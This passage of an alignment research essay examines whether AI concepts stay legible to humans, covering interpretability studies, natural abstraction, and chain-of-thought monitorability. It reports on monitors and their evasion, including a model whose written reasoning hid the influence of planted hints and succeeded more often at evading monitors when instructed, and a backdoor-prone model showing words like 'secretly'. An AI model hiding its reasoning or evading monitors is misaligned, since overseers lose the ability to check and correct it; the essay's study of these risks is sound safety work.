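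A stricter standard would cover the whole model at once. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, describes the thinking of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic. Olah believed people could eventually turn a neural network into code they understand, although the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. His colleague Gabriel Goh added in the comments that the understandable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. A team might be able to read that much code over several years, but nobody could do it in forty hours. So two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether a model is legible, because they allow different amounts of effort for reading it. The deferral plan can use the weaker test, since researchers only have to read the concepts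 that an assistant's answer depends on.

### Internals, written reasoning and teaching

People can learn an AI's concepts by reading its internal representations, by reading the reasoning it writes, or by having the AI teach them the concepts. Any one of these methods can fail while the others work.

With today's models, written reasoning is much easier to read than internals. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, mostly in plain language. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when a generative model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses the words it does. The reverse could also happen if a model writes in a private shorthand, or writes nothing, while a probe of its internals still shows clearly that it distinguishes wind-packed snow from other snow.

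People can learn from an AI even when they can't read its internals. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the game of go as an example in his review of Hubinger's post, about a year after the post appeared. Players had changed how they play in the corners after studying the moves and win estimates of superhuman programs. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside those programs.

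Teaching can also fail simply because the learner lacks the concepts that the new one depends on. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. Even if she were honest and spoke the local language, she would have great trouble explaining how the devices work. Before she could teach her listeners what a transistor is, she would have to teach them about charge, current and the other concepts it depends on.

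*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. What counts as a human concept therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" wasn't one a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that nobody now understands. By this definition, an AI could make an alien concept human by teaching it to one person, but that would be a weak safeguard if every other overseer had to rely on that person's account of it.

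Honest written reasoning might be enough for concepts that people already have, even if nobody could read the AI's internals. But if a concept is new, the AI also has to succeed in teaching it to people. Otherwise, researchers could see that an assistant was using the concept, and even predict when it would apply, but they couldn't judge whether applying it was a good idea.

### Whether a network has an ontology at all

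When people talk about an AI's ontology, they assume that a mind first turns its input into objects and categories, and then reasons about them. In symbols, F(x) = R(O(x)), where F is the whole system, O turns the input x into concepts, and R does the reasoning. This picture comes largely from how thinking feels to people, and the way developers train neural networks doesn't require it.

A forty-layer network applies its layers in sequence, so we could cut it between any two adjacent layers and call everything before the cut O and everything after it R. That gives 39 candidate ontologies, which may not match. If we also required R to resemble recognisable inference, such as the Bayes nets that Christiano and colleagues use in their vault example, perhaps no cut would qualify. The network might just filter its input repeatedly, with useful abstractions scattered across its layers and no point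 at which its description of the world is complete. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts that an agent can have several ontologies, as people do, and that the idea of reading one from the inside might turn out to be incoherent.

Most of this doubt doesn't apply to the avalanche test, because the test deals with one concept at a time and requires only a description that predicts. The forecaster can learn how the model treats wind-packed snow even if the relevant computation is spread over a dozen layers. But if the model used one computation to forecast avalanches and a different one to advise skiers, her description would work in one setting and fail in the other. There would then be no single concept for her to read, and neither better tools nor a better education would help.

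### Olah's curve

Olah drew a curve of how readable models are as they become more capable. Hubinger's account, which Olah confirmed was accurate, gives a reason for each part of it:

1. The simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is a list of weights.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read because they don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need. They rely on confused substitutes that only roughly track the real thing.
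3. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisper and closer to human ones, so readability rises until models reach roughly human level.
4. Beyond that point, models move on to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien, and readability falls.

Olah based the rise on his experience with vision models, where stronger models had seemed easier to interpret. The final fall was a hypothesis about systems that didn't exist yet. In a comment under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he later warned readers not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He also listed other explanations for the rise. The stronger models might have had richer data and so memorised fewer quirks, or they might have had less superposition (where a network stores more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in several),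 or the pattern might be specific to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the pattern holds for language models, because the smallest ones turned out to be fairly easy to interpret.

Filan raised a different problem: a model's concepts can be simple but still hard to recover. Humans understand human concepts easily, but neuroscientists find it difficult to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. So the third step supports a claim about which concepts models use, but a claim about what people can find inside models needs a further argument. This objection affects the fourth step less, because people will have trouble understanding an alien concept even after they find it.

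Someone asked Olah where on the curve he would put AlphaGo Zero, the go program that learned by playing itself. He could only speculate, but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful once learned but take "more and more effort to understand". On this view, e(c) rises but does not suddenly become infinite.

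Hubinger disagreed with Olah about the last part of the curve. He thought readability falls there only because the graph assumes an unaided human overseer. If the overseer had AI help (an "amplified" overseer), he found it plausible that readability would keep rising or level off at a high value. His reply works best if some helper is still readable and good enough to study the stronger model, which is the condition U(m) < L.

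### Natural abstraction

Wentworth is more optimistic because he thinks the structure of the world limits which concepts are worth having. His natural abstraction hypothesis, described in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that the world contains a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of mind will converge, and that most human concepts belong to it. His theory is that these abstractions come from the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

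A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and anyone who wants to pick it up needs to know little more. Noise wipes out nearly all the other details before they can affect anything across the room. Wentworth has proved a version of this for worlds where things directly affect only what is near them. Over long distances, only information that is transmitted almost perfectly remains relevant. A mind that wants to predict or influence distant things will therefore track those few quantities, whatever it is made of.

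He also argues from how babies learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice can pick out other apples. By his rough count, a learner who considered every possible way of dividing one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, so babies must already expect certain kinds of things to have names. This is good evidence that people share such expectations. But babies all have human brains, so we can't tell from it how much these expectations come from the world rather than the brain. Only the part that comes from the world would carry over to an AI.

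The most precise form of the hypothesis is a theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It addresses the problem that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. In the theorem, two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a hidden variable, or latent, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. A latent has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

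Alice can be certain that Bob's latent contains hers, Λᴬ, exactly when Λᴬ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is sufficient because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Λᴬ if each of them reveals it. It is also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Λᴬ would have to be a function of either one. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

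The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets the condition. Someone can work it out from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one portion don't help them predict the other. The exact bias of a coin fails the condition. Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of a thousand. Either batch is usually enough to show which side the coin favours, so anyone who can explain why the batches resemble each other can also work out which side that is. But neither batch is enough to determine the exact bias, so if Alice thinks in exact biases, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's terms can express hers.

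If Alice is a person and Bob is the predictor in the vault, the theorem guarantees that a direct translator f(z) exists for any human concept that meets the condition. To read an assistant's concepts, people need the roles reversed, so the assistant's concept must meet the condition. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent. The two parties must also make the same predictions about the observations, but people want help from AI partly because it will predict things they can't. Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't limit the time needed to find or compute it, so a translatable concept could still fail the forty-hour test.

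*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to doubt the convergence itself. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and the choice among them may depend on the chooser's needs and brain. There may also be more useful abstractions than ours, which a system under pressure to predict well would find. A defender of natural abstraction can accept the second point. Someone who grew up in the tropics has no concept of snow but will recognise it as a distinct thing the first time they see it. People might recognise an AI's new concepts in the same way, at least until they became too large to fit in a human brain.

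### Alien concepts, and degrees of alienness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, took the opposite view in a list of dangers he published in 2022. He wrote that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He saw this as a separate problem from the difficulty of reading a network's numbers, because even if people could see what the numbers inside GPT-3 represented, it would very likely not translate well into human thinking.

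Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) works out the consequences and identifies this as the main difference between his expectations and Yudkowsky's. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's internal language would take more space than the system has. Tools for reading models would then find correlations that break in new situations, and better engineering wouldn't fix this. The mismatch would grow as systems became more powerful. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right about this. That estimate covers only the concepts, and the window could still fail for other reasons even if Yudkowsky is wrong about them.

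Yudkowsky's reply under the post was milder than the passage from 2022. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because concepts used only to predict the natural world are likely to overlap noticeably with ours. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on how the mind using them works.

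His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy or hard in itself, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, though he thinks a mapping to the human concept might still exist. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. If he is right, the concepts that overseers most want to translate are the ones least like anything in the AI.

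Others in the discussion thought this conclusion too pessimistic. One commenter agreed that human values depend on what goes on inside humans, but pointed out that predictions about human behaviour do too, so a system that predicts people well would have an efficient way to represent what they value. Wentworth tentatively accepts something similar for the concept "easy for a human to understand", but adds that an AI wouldn't use it the way people do. If this argument is right, a target model's concept of consent could still be translated. The argument gives less reason to expect the same of an assistant's own standards, because they describe the assistant and not the people it studies.

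*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also applies Olah's curve to different kinds of concept. It predicts no final fall for everyday perceptual concepts, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will become alien, since people have replaced ancient Greek physics while keeping much the same idea of a dog. It predicts the same for specialised concepts that exist only for some activity, as "pawn" exists for chess. This doesn't quite contradict Yudkowsky's view, since an AI could share our concept of an electron and also invent physics that we don't have.

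### Where each view puts the legibility limit

If Olah's curve is right, L lies some way above human level, and its exact position depends on how much time people will spend on each concept. The time e(c) falls as models approach human level and then climbs, so people who are willing to spend months on a concept can follow the models further than people who have a week. Each further increase in L would take more time than the last.

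If a strong form of natural abstraction is true, the highest L that people could reach is far above human level, but L with current tools may be low. Wentworth doesn't think people can read that far today. *The Plan* (2025), the latest version of his research strategy, starts by resolving basic confusions about abstraction and agency, so that interpretability works and generalises robustly. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal to give it.

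If Yudkowsky's 2022 view is right, models passed L years ago. He was writing about GPT-3, which was far too weak to do research, so U would be greater than L and the window would never open. Amodei's remark about the financial summary could also suggest that models have passed L, at least for precise reading of their internals. But Amodei is describing ignorance, which better tools might fix, while Yudkowsky is describing a mismatch that would remain even after they did. A failed attempt to read a model doesn't by itself show which of these caused the failure.

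Yudkowsky's later view gives each kind of concept k its own limit, Lₖ. For a job that depends on several kinds, the limit that matters is the lowest:

L(job) = the smallest Lₖ among the kinds of concept the job needs

Concept translation requires nearly all of these kinds of concept. An assistant has to describe activity inside the target, which is a form of predicting a natural system, so the concepts it uses for this should stay readable longest. It also needs concepts about action to choose which experiment to run. It has to judge when an explanation is simple, when two cases are similar and when the evidence is good enough, and the concepts behind these judgments may depend on how the assistant works. It may also invent specialised concepts for patterns in the target that nobody has seen before.

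If these limits are far apart, people will stop understanding the assistant's judgements while they can still understand its measurements. Suppose the assistant recommends one translation of "consent" over another because the first is simpler. Researchers could check every number in its report and find no mistakes. But if "simpler" means something like "takes fewer steps in my own circuits", they would misunderstand the reason for the recommendation they were accepting.

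## Evidence on whether more capable models are harder to read

Olah expected models to become more readable until they reach roughly human level, and less readable after that. Testing this directly would require measuring e(c), the reading time for a typical concept, across a series of increasingly capable models. Researchers have mostly relied on easier measurements. They have asked people to guess what makes part of a network respond, compared networks with brains, and checked how much an overseer can infer from what a model writes.

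Several of these experiments measure how closely a model resembles people, which is only indirect evidence about L. For example, a network might recognise a species of fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. No person would identify a fish that way, but anyone can easily understand the rule.

### Vision models

Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability came from vision models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for such a rise, which they had two reasons to expect. Models that learn from more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same image features as people do. Larger networks also have more units, so they have less need to use each one for several purposes.

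Researchers compared nine image classifiers. The oldest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest has 89 million. Some had learned from a million images and others from 400 million. The researchers picked 767 units at random across the nine models. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images they thought would activate it more. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

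With real photographs as examples, workers scored about 80% whichever model the unit came from. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and workers scored slightly lower on units from the newest designs than on those from GoogLeNet. So readability did not improve across these models, and any decline was small.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two test images were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For two of the models, scores dropped sharply when the experiment was repeated with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. When the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs, scores dropped almost to chance. Workers could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but had little idea where its concept ended, which is why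 the avalanche test in the previous section needs near misses.

A larger limitation, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment assumes single units stand for features. If networks spread each feature over many units, a flat result could just mean that people were looking at the wrong things in every model. The researchers also couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, because its developers hadn't released it.

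As networks have become more accurate at classifying images, their ability to predict brain activity has clearly risen and then fallen. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examines recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Researchers usually fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the activity in one layer of a network, then test the formula on new recordings. For years, more accurate networks also predicted the neurons better, until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70% and the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have done worse since then. An earlier paper by Linsley and colleagues, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), had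 already reported the decline.

The same pattern appeared with a second set of recordings and hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with a closer resemblance to the monkeys. Among the more accurate ones, neither size nor training data nor design explained the differences in resemblance.

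A third comparison used people instead of monkeys. In an online game, players highlighted the parts of an image that showed what the object was. The researchers mapped which pixels most influenced each network's decision and compared these maps with the players'. The best match came from a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, and it explained about half of the variation in the players' maps. Networks more accurate than that one matched people much less well, because they had begun to use background textures, watermarks and other cues that people mostly ignore.

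This has the same shape as Olah's curve, but the networks becoming less like people doesn't mean they had become harder to read. A watermark, for example, is about as easy to understand as a concept can be. Workers understood the units of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested about equally well. Those models ranged from about 60% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet, on both sides of the 70% at which resemblance to the monkeys began to fall. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that resemblance and readability fall together.

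Training can also reverse the drift. In 2022, Fel and colleagues developed harmonization, a method that rewards a network both for classifying images correctly and for relying on the parts of the image that people highlighted. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks make decisions more like people's and predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better. So when a network stops resembling people depends on its training as well as its accuracy.

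### Language models and human readers

Psychologists have compared language models with people by timing how long readers spend on each word. People slow down at words they don't expect. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the surprisal of the word that comes next is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and an almost certain word has a surprisal near zero. If a model's expectations are like a reader's, its surprisal should predict where the reader slows down.

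*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) describes early studies that consistently found better language models predicted reading times better, but reports the opposite result for larger models. To find out why, Oh and Schuler (2023) compared models that varied systematically in size and amount of training text in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. Most models of a contemporary size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With more training, they continued to improve at predicting text but got worse at predicting reading times. The researchers conclude that the large quantity of training text is mainly responsible for the poorer fit.

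This is another rise and fall, but the peak comes at about two billion tokens, and current models train on trillions. If that peak marked the limit of legibility, models would have passed it before they could write a coherent page, yet people have since read the written reasoning of far more capable models. More likely, a model trained on much more text than any person has read predicts obscure names and set phrases more easily than a person would. That makes it a worse model of a human reader without making its concepts any stranger.

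### Whether models converge

Natural abstraction predicts that different minds will arrive at similar concepts. The platonic representation hypothesis makes a related claim about neural networks, and tsogt's argument for weaker interpreters relies on it. Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024 and expected models to converge even when one works with images and another with text.

To measure this, researchers give two models matching items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. They might then find the ten items that each model places closest to a given item, and count how many appear in both lists. This compares local neighbourhoods, while other measures compare the whole arrangement of items.

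*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 40 layers have 1,600, so the larger models have more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of luck by shuffling the items, so that each photograph no longer went with its own caption, and recalculating the scores.

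According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in whole-arrangement agreement disappeared after this correction. Larger models still matched each other more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a best-of-all-layers score in this way can itself remove the growth, so they consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

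Nobody in this exchange measured whether a person can read the shared representation. Convergence matters more for U(m) than for L, because a weaker assistant that groups things as the target does already has some of what it needs to describe the target's concepts. But a concept's neighbours don't determine its boundary. Two avalanche models could both represent wind-packed snow as most similar to refrozen snow and still differ on which of the two covers a particular slope.

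### Inside language models

The most impressive recent demonstration that people can read a language model's internals is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns the model's internal state at a given moment into a list of words.

At each layer ℓ, a language model holds a long vector of numbers, h_ℓ. A small change to h_ℓ carries through the remaining layers and alters the final vector, from which the model computes a score for every word it might write. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much each small change alters the final vector, and averaged this over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

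J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read a state, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's last step, which converts a final vector into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The averaging separates what the model could talk about from what it happens to be about to write in one prompt.

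When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code, identified what a protein does from its raw sequence, and recognised search results as an attempt to hijack it. In a model prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed words including "secretly" and "trick". The model also uses these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, it could still speak fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

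This counts against the most pessimistic view of L. If networks used only untranslatable concepts, English words wouldn't pick out states that the model needs for its reasoning. But the lens can output only words from the model's vocabulary, and its basic form can output only single-token words. For a concept that no human word fits, it would still print a list of words, which might look like noise or, worse, like a familiar concept close to the real one. This makes the lens poorly suited to counting unreadable concepts.

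Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the structure only approximately. Its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part to thoughts a person can put into words, and the rest to the processing that adjusts your posture while you read. A researcher checking an assistant's reasons would want to know about both parts.

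Success on one model also can't show whether the next will be harder to read. To test this, researchers could apply the lens to successive generations of models, give people only the resulting lists of words, and measure how well they predict what each model does next. Automatic feature labels could provide a similar series of measurements if the labelling model stayed the same while the target model grew. That experiment would also give a first estimate of how steeply U(m) rises.

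### Why written reasoning is readable

People can check a model's chain of thought without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, urges developers to preserve this ability. The paper also gives a structural reason why the chain of thought should contain real reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, in which information passes through a stack of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads its own text.

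A model with 100 layers can perform only about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something. For a problem that needs a thousand steps, it must use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model first learned to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues call this combination of having to write and being readable the "externalized reasoning property". This property applies only to tasks hard enough to require writing. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but further training could remove this tendency.

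They list several ways written reasoning could become less informative. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, whatever its reasoning looks like, and earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift away from readable English. Developers might also reward the reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which would teach the model to leave things out. Even if they reward only final answers, pressure to make those answers look good can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Finally, a new architecture might let models reason at length without writing anything.

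Korbak and colleagues argue all this from how the models work and from earlier studies, without taking measurements of their own. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon took some in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. To test the grader, they scrambled good reasoning or deleted steps from it, and the scores fell as they should.

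Emmons and colleagues graded the reasoning of five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles, counting only questions the model had answered correctly. The models' average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage, but they consider most of the differences negligible. The few low marks for legibility went mostly to repetitive or convoluted reasoning.

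A high score means that the text would justify the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. The researchers say that nobody can yet directly measure whether it did. The grader was also a language model, which may understand text that would confuse a person. The questions were hard enough to require written reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores how often a model does without it on easier work.

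Researchers can test whether a model becomes harder to read as it becomes more capable by following it through reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) did this with small models that were rewarded for answers a program could check. Capability was only weakly and inconsistently related to monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the two rose together in mathematics but tended to move in opposite directions elsewhere. In a model with four billion, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding. Models this small are far from any plausible L, but the result suggests that becoming more capable doesn't automatically make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

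### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements.

In the main tests, Astra performed a task, and then GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions asked whether a hint that the researchers had planted influenced the answer. Others asked which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. The monitor saw either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything. OpenAI summarises the results with a score that combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present with how often it correctly reports that it is absent:

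g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that calls everything cheating scores zero.

For most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought was less informative to the monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the gap arose because Astra produced more very short or empty chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two of the test environments. In one of these, which concerned health questions and a patient's opinion, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, so a person reading it could be misled about where the answer came from.

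Astra's actions and final answers, by contrast, were more informative to a monitor than its predecessor's. On the same health questions, for instance, its final answers mentioned the planted information more often. OpenAI attributes other parts of this improvement to flaws in the tests. A monitor with access to everything still generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute examined the text itself and found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than OpenAI's two previous models and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute's evaluators could still generally understand the reasoning, and they expect that some of the unclear phrases would make sense with more context. They have preliminary evidence that the text becomes less readable later in long tasks.

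Their measurement of what Astra can do without written reasoning is more worrying. They estimated that, with no chain of thought, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that takes a human 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the estimate was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The institute warns that Astra's estimate may be too high, since the model might have seen some of the problems in training. If it is even roughly right, many tasks that used to require written reasoning no longer do. Korbak and colleagues had predicted this would happen as models learned to do more complex reasoning internally.

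OpenAI found that Astra follows instructions about how its own reasoning should look far more often than earlier models, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it succeeded more often than its predecessor, but they found no sign that it can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside text about something else. Monitors therefore keep much of their value for tasks that still need a chain of thought.

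Architecture is another possible cause, but OpenAI is quite confident that it doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can run information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a word. On Korbak and colleagues' argument, each extra pass allows more reasoning steps that leave no text. The safety researchers who raised concerns were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

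Further training may be able to restore readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that makes a chain of thought more informative about what the model will do. This training restored much of the lost information in models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning. It is unknown whether it would work on a stronger model whose reasoning had become uninformative on its own.

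OpenAI compared two of its own models, which is too few to establish a trend, and used one of them as the monitor. Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect scores don't contradict the decline, because they come only from hard questions that required models to write out their reasoning, while Astra's losses come mostly from writing less.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

The best evidence that people can learn an AI's own concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a superhuman program that had learned by playing itself, for concepts that did not seem to occur in human games. They kept those that a weaker network could learn from example positions, and showed examples to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters tried to solve the positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new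 positions that involved the same concepts. All four improved. So the best human players could learn some concepts from beyond human chess, as Olah had hoped for go. But because the study kept only teachable concepts, it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The grandmasters' better moves also don't meet the previous section's standard for legibility, which requires a description. And nobody doubted AlphaZero's strength at chess, whereas someone learning a new concept from a research assistant would also have to find out whether the concept was any good.

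### Which kind of reading is getting harder

People can learn an AI's concepts by reading what it writes, studying its internals, or being taught by it. Only the first shows a measured decline at the frontier. That decline is recent, was measured from one model to the next, and comes more from missing text than from text nobody can understand. In the vision experiments, models drifted away from human strategies, but people's ability to read single units changed little. The Jacobian lens has since made more of a capable language model's internals readable than before. The evidence on teaching is one encouraging result in one game.

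If assistants do more of their thinking without writing it down, people will need better tools for reading their internals just to follow an assistant's argument as well as they do now.

None of these studies places L at a particular capability level. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said where that limit is. The results also suggest that L may not be a fixed point on a scale of capability. Harmonization changed how closely vision networks resembled people, Astra was easier to monitor when it reasoned at greater length, and a new architecture could eliminate written reasoning without making a model more capable. A forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability is therefore not enough to determine t_L, the date when the last useful assistant becomes unreadable.

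## Whether assistants become useful before they become unreadable

The window for a target model m exists only if U(m) < L, that is, if assistants become good enough to study m before they become unreadable to people. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, but we can still argue about which comes first.

Current assistants are good at searching for candidate representations and running interventions, and people can still follow most of what they write, so U is fairly clearly below L for those tasks. The dispute is about tasks that need judgement, such as choosing between two translations that fit every clear case.

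Many alignment plans assume that AI assistants will become useful before they become unreadable. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* finds that having AI do alignment research is central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to independent plans by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Ngo had earlier told Yudkowsky, in a published conversation, that he was more optimistic partly because "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work". Carlsmith describes an opposing camp, which expects AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. As he understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also think ordinary humans can't make that progress, so humanity would have to enhance human intelligence first and hold AI back in the meantime.

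### Learning something and explaining it

The most developed argument against the window comes from Christiano and colleagues. They consider using AI assistants to do science and teach people the results, so that a human operator could stage subtler tricks in the vault and label them correctly. They assume that the assistants are honest and report their findings as well as they can. The plan can still fail:

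1. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. It keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not anyone understands it.
2. Science improves people's picture of the world only through changes they understand.
3. For some kinds of knowledge, gradient descent may need much less computation than science.
4. So training an assistant that can teach people everything a model knows may take much more computation than training the model.

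They again use the example of a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, and find it very plausible that a model able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more to train than one that only predicts the fold. If so, assistants in the vault example could teach people only as much as the developers could afford to train them to explain, and the reporter could still miss an attack that exploited something people hadn't been taught.

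Suppose that explaining a model takes r times as much computation as training it, and that the computation available for the largest training run grows by a factor of g every year. An assistant that can explain today's best model then arrives log r / log g years after that model. With invented values of 100 for r and 4 for g, the delay is about 3.3 years.

But a delay doesn't put U above L. The argument is about how much computation and time an assistant needs, and one that needs a lot of both may still be readable. In this example it has to be, because it teaches people through steps they understand. Christiano and colleagues care about these demands because they want a competitive solution, which uses only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. A developer willing to use a hundred times more computation, or to wait three years, could still use the window,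 though that is a lot to ask of companies that are racing each other.

They also offer the argument as a counterexample to a method that is supposed to work in every case. They say that either process could take less effort for a given kind of knowledge, and they don't estimate how often each one does. Concept translation also doesn't require translating everything a model knows. Someone who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without learning how the thief took it. But somebody still has to find where the model represents the diamond's absence, and that may take a lot of effort too.

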